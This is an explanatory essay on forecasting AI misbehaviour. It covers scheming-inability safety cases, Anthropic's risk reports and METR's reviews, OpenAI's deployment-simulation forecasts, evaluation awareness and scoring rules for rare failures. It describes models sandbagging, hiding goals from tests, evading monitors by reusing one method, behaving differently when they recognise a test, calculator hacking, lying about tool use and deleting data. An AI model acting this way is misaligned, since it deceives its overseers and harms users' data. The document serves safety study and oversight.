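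The researchers use the tests in a "scheming inability" safety case. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. Passing does not imply that a model is dangerous, since it may have no tendency to scheme and may lack other skills it would need. None of the leading models they tested in 2025 reached a concerning level of either ability.

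Part of the gap soon closed. DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Gemini 3 Pro solved them almost every time, although it did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the stealth tests. Later models have also shown signs of situational awareness outside these tests. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut much less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

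More recently, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, when told to do so. Anthropic considered this an approximate upper limit on the model's ability, because the test gave it a fully hidden place to reason. METR expects that extra training could raise the score further (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic also told METR about flaws in the experiment that probably made the score too high. This somewhat reassured METR, but also made it slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in Anthropic's report had undetected errors.

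A test is more convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability when the testers have tried harder to make the model succeed. METR objected that Anthropic's limited evidence on the ability to hide reasoning did not come from strong methods, such as training the model for the task. A weak test can make the capability factor look like zero when a different prompt, or a few more months of ordinary training, would bring the ability out. A model might also sandbag, or fail on purpose. Doing this across many tests without leaving signs would require some of the stealth that the tests measure, so the concern grows as models improve.

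### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers already use capability ingredients to argue that their models are safe. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance against harms that would require long, highly reliable work while avoiding detection. It has since published further reports, whose ratings of the risk from misaligned models have gradually risen:

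| Report, 2026 | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses an event one stage before a catastrophe, in which sabotage by a model inside an organisation greatly raises the chance of a later disaster, for example by 50% or more. The model might do this by distorting safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers.

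Anthropic made four claims about this risk. First, its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals. Second, it found no evidence of such goals when it tested Opus 4.6. Third, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. Fourth, the model was too weak at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm with Anthropic's security and monitoring in place.

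METR agreed with the overall rating but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals. The tests that found no such goals are reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. If the model can recognise the tests and behave deceptively in them, the claim that it has no dangerous goals and the claim that it could not hide them fail together, much as one password can make several steps of an attack easier.

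METR also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. In a separate review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

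METR also based its view of the sabotage risk partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. That is useful evidence about a model already in use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

The April edition, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), divides the calculation into whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. By then, limited opportunity did little to reduce the risk. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions in question, and that limits on its access were not enough to rule out any of the six routes to harm the report considered.

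Anthropic also gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these posed a significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

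The rise to "low" in August followed the cybersecurity test incidents, which Anthropic said had increased its uncertainty. The first of eight claims in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Several of the other claims depend on it. For example, Anthropic treats the fact that it hasn't observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, which makes sense only if a misaligned model would have left signs.

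In the August report, Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to make several attempts at most kinds of reversible harm, many of them where monitors can see. It expects to detect at least one attempt and then fix the problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each. If the chances are independent, the monitor has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. But if the model always uses the same method, and the monitor can detect only half of the possible methods, the chance stays at 50% however many attempts the model makes.

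In their October review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but METR says the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

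If METR is right, the estimate was reassuring mostly because one of the factors multiplied together was low, and that is the factor AI companies work hardest to increase.

### How long a missing ingredient protects

If the coding agent cannot disable the backups, the catastrophe cannot happen, no matter how often the agent has the opportunity, what it would choose to do or how poor the monitoring is. The company also doesn't need to assume that the steps are independent, because the chance that all of them succeed can never exceed the chance that any one of them does. A missing capability is therefore much stronger evidence against a catastrophe than a series of moderately small probabilities multiplied together.

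The test must be at least as easy for the agent as the real task. The agent should have good tools and plenty of time, and testers should make a serious effort to get the model's best performance. If the agent still fails all 300 of 300 attempts, its success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

That result describes one version of the agent, and the limit can disappear quickly. Suppose the odds of disabling the backups grow tenfold with every six months of progress, starting from 1 in 10,000:

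| Months from now | Success rate | Chance that 300 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 12 | 1% | 95% |
| 18 | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| 24 | 50% | Nearly 100% |

For most of the first year, the test would probably show nothing. A year after the first likely warning, the agent would succeed half the time. If progress were twice as fast, the company would have only six months. Anthropic planned to publish its risk reports every three to six months, so it might publish only one or two during the whole change.

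AI progress may well have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

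The other factors are also likely to rise as models gain the missing capability. Anthropic expects that once models are as capable as its own research scientists, companies will give them important technical work with very little human oversight, which would increase the opportunities for harm. A more capable model may also evade monitors more easily. If the agent's success rate rises tenfold, its access to backups rises fivefold and the monitor misses twice as many attempts, the overall risk rises a hundredfold. A forecast that changed only the capability factor would miss most of this increase.

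Anthropic's assessment of automated research shows how quickly such an argument can become outdated. In February, Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 far from able to automate all the work required for research in key fields. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so the lack of full automation did not rule out all of the risk. In August, Anthropic was using a warning threshold based on speed. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described this threshold as progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to accelerate it.

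Anthropic reported that it had not reached this threshold. However, it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios (2026) in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, and less than three months after publishing its original judgement, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

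METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A company should set a warning threshold well short of the dangerous level, so crossing it does not mean a catastrophe is likely. But the models were nearly four months old by the time METR published its view.

### The accuracy of capability forecasts

A company could try to predict when a missing capability will arrive and plan its safeguards around that date. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and members of the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

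Todd had expected faster progress than most. He had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32%. Models reached 94% by September. The odds of success were then 33 times what his prediction implied.

An error of this size compounds when a forecaster multiplies several capability factors. If a catastrophe takes five independent steps and the forecaster expects a 32% success rate at each, the estimated chance of completing them all is 0.3%. If the actual rate is 94%, the chance is 73%. With one required step, the same error would mean the risk is only about three times higher than forecast.

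The forecast for FrontierMath missed by an unusually large margin, and mathematics may be a poor guide to other abilities. Mathematical answers are easy to check, which makes it easier to train a model to find them. Success at deceiving a monitor or planning for months is harder to check, so progress there could be slower, and it could also be harder to notice.

Developers can make the argument safer by stating in advance when it will no longer apply. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report set conditions for applying its conclusions to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, so those two models needed a new assessment. METR wanted the report on Opus 4.6 to include more predictions that could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model could complete.

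The company could run the 300 backup attempts on every new version of the coding agent before release and stop relying on the agent's inability as soon as one succeeds. Under the assumptions in the table, that would probably give it about a year to strengthen the gate and the monitor, or six months if progress were twice as fast. The safeguards take time to build and test, so the company should start on them while the agent still fails every attempt.

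## Comparing forecasts with what deployed models did

Once customers are using the coding agent, the company can count the agent's failures and compare the count with its forecast. OpenAI has made this comparison for several ChatGPT models. It tracked failures much more common than catastrophes, so it had enough of them to see where the forecasts went wrong.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

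Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new model would misbehave by having it continue conversations that users had with its predecessor. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
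2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misconduct, and add any to the list of categories to track.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader (another language model), have it label the replies, and record the share in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

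Nobody picked the conversations for being dangerous, so the share of bad replies is itself the forecast and needs no weighting.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, which included disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as lying about the results of a web search. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers finalized those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

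The method was compared with two simpler ones. The first uses Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports. The set consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so this method is a form of red-team enrichment. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of model and category. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly a factor of 15.

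A high correlation is easy to achieve here. Every recent model states invented facts far more often than it produces extremist content, so almost any sensible forecast will get the order of the categories roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. In the test that Williams and colleagues planned in advance, the simulation was no better overall than reusing the old rates (p = 0.66).

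The simulation did better in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The table shows how often its forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the actual rate.

| Categories | Closer than the previous model's rate | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

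A developer cares most about the categories that change, but cannot know before release which ones they will be.

The simulation was also good at forecasting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three model changes, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers included misaligned actions, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

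Three of the six wrong forecasts from Challenging Prompts were about extremist content. None of the models produced extremist content in that test, so it forecast no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6.

### The calculator-hacking miss

The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This form of reward hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so they had forecast a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled.

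After release, the researchers could find out where such errors came from by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

The two rates on the right that mention conversations come from simulations with GPT-5.4. The first factor shows the effect of using conversations from the previous model. The second factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it shows how much the test environment differed from the real one.

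The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the real service, a difference they have since corrected. The choice of conversations mattered less, though they think using only the most recent ones would have helped.

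Before releasing the next agent, the company could run a version of this check by replaying the current agent's tasks in simulation with the current agent, whose real failure rate it already knows. If the simulated rate is 20 times too low, the simulation's forecast for the next agent is probably unreliable too.

### Replaying a coding agent's work

A simulated chat needs little more than the earlier messages, but a simulated coding agent also needs files, databases and network services. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the deletions the company wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the responses that the agent's tools would have returned.

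The researchers tested their simulation method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real continuation of a session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave more information to the model that imitated the tools: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

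OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to failures closer to those that concern the company. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 and 73 of Sol's. It flagged none at level 4, which covers misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the level 4 rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000.

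Some of the difference between the two models may come from the monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misconduct less often than Sol's.

A monitor may also underrate a kind of failure it has no instructions for. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers removed each known category from the monitor's instructions and tested the monitor on examples of that category. It still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4.

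### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about grading or oversight.

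| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The model could identify almost every conventional test when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

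If a model recognises a share a of its tests, the failure rate in testing is

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the coding agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 2% of runs that it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of its tests, the company will measure a rate of 0.02%, a hundred times too low. But if recognising a test doesn't change its behaviour, the measured rate will be right.

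*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. In one study of open-weight models, stating that a situation was a test had little effect on what the models did next. In another, it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and in a third, it made covert misconduct less common.

Awareness can also make the measured rate too high. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may do harmful things because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody will get hurt. Models in that investigation often described a service as real at one point in a run and as simulated at another, so it can be hard to tell what a model believed when it acted.

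Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested even when the test replays real tasks. In the Astra simulation, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that models may act on awareness they never put into words, which this filter would miss.

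Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's own runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Severe failures may be especially hard to test for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it covers arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model given such work could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the files and tools are. Testers would also have no past conversations about such work to replay.

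### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, the public set of conversations they also used for the comparison with Petri's rankings. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the rates in the private data.

For 95% of the forecasts, the actual rate was within about a factor of eleven of the prediction. If the company's forecast of ten deletions a month were off by up to that much, the true number could be anywhere from about one to 110. Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would do better, the WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

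In six categories linked to work by agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the method's errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll give an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all the misaligned actions, including these six, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. WildChat's old and mostly short chats contain little that resembles an agent's work. Deleting a database would be an agent's failure, so the company should not use old public chats to forecast it.

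### Failures too rare or too new to replay

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the coding agent deleted a customer's data once in every 200,000 tasks, it would delete 50 customers' data a month. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. They suggest addressing this with stratified sampling, weighted towards risky conversations.

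Discovering an unknown failure takes more cases than measuring a known one, because someone has to notice the pattern. The researchers assumed that their search would catch any new misconduct that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They found none. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds of misconduct more common than about 1 in 35,000. If a search of the coding agent's work had the same result, an undiscovered failure could still happen almost 290 times a month.

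Even a very large sample of old conversations will miss failures that depend on a new ability. Suppose the next version of the agent can manage backups. No customer has asked the current version to do this, so no past task would lead the new one to erase a backup. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from a series of similar models and do not show that the method would work after such a change.

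The simulations also replaced only the model's final response in each conversation. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may not hold for a coding agent, because a more persistent new version could reach situations that the old version never did.

### Keeping score for rare events

Forecasters can make a forecast look good by adjusting it after they see the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring method on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors they found in the figures for the rival methods.

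The table gives each version's p-value, the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large if the methods were equally good.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| After release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One error was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the previous model's rates look like a worse forecast than they were. The researchers do not treat the final result against Challenging Prompts as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Readers can judge how much the changes mattered only because the researchers published every version.

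The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), works badly for rare events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that on average it favours a forecast of zero over any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the agent deletes data in 1 task in 100,000, a forecast of 3 in 100,000 would on average score worse than a forecast of zero. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the score therefore encourages forecasts that are too low.

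A likelihood-based score measures how probable the forecast made the actual result. For K failures in N tasks and a forecast rate of p, the loss is

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Some scoring rules give a forecast of zero an infinite loss if one failure occurs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this type of rule for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

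It still penalizes moderate underestimates lightly. Suppose the agent makes 100 deletions in 10 million tasks. A forecast of 1,000 deletions loses about 670 points more than a perfect forecast, while a forecast of 10 loses about 140 more. A forecast would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,200 to lose as much as one that is ten times too high. A company more worried about underestimates could instead use an adjustable loss like Parulekar and Liu's.

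Williams and colleagues avoid forecasts of zero by estimating the failure rate from K failures in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1). This barely changes the estimate for common failures, but when there are no failures, the forecast depends only on N. With no deletions in 10,000 tests, the estimated rate is 1 in 20,000, or 500 deletions a month. With none in a million tests, the forecast would fall to five a month.

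Even with a good score, a single rare event provides little evidence about a forecast. In the earlier example of an agent that deliberately destroys data and hides the evidence, the company expected 0.02 catastrophes a month, or 0.18 if its monitor was much weaker than it seemed. A month without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by only 1.17 to 1, and a year without one favours it by about 7 to 1. It would take 19 months without a catastrophe to reach 20 to 1, and by then the company would probably have replaced the agent.

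The company can test its forecasts sooner by pooling many kinds of failure. Suppose it forecasts 50 different rare failures at 0.02 a month each, or one a month in total. If all of them are nine times as common, it should expect nine a month. A single month with one failure favours the original forecasts over the higher rates by about 330 to 1. This tests whether the forecasts are generally too low, but one of the 50 could still be badly wrong.

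Earthquake researchers face the same problem. They divide a region into small cells, most of which have no large earthquake during the test, and average each forecast's score over all the cells. Serafini and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasts' scores. If the interval includes zero, they express no preference between the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues pooled their categories with a sign-flip test. They took the difference between two methods' losses in each category and calculated how often randomly reversing the signs of these differences would produce an average at least as favourable as the one observed. That proportion is the p-value, and the lowest it can be is 1 in 2 with one category and 1 in 32 with five.

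Common failures can dominate a pooled score, because being wrong by the same factor affects the score more when the failure is more frequent. In the comparison between the simulation and the previous model's rates, fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000 replies, had about 70 times as much effect as extremist content. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score. If the company pooled deletions with unrequested file changes, the file changes would determine the result. It should therefore publish a separate score for its most severe failures, even if that score takes years to become informative.
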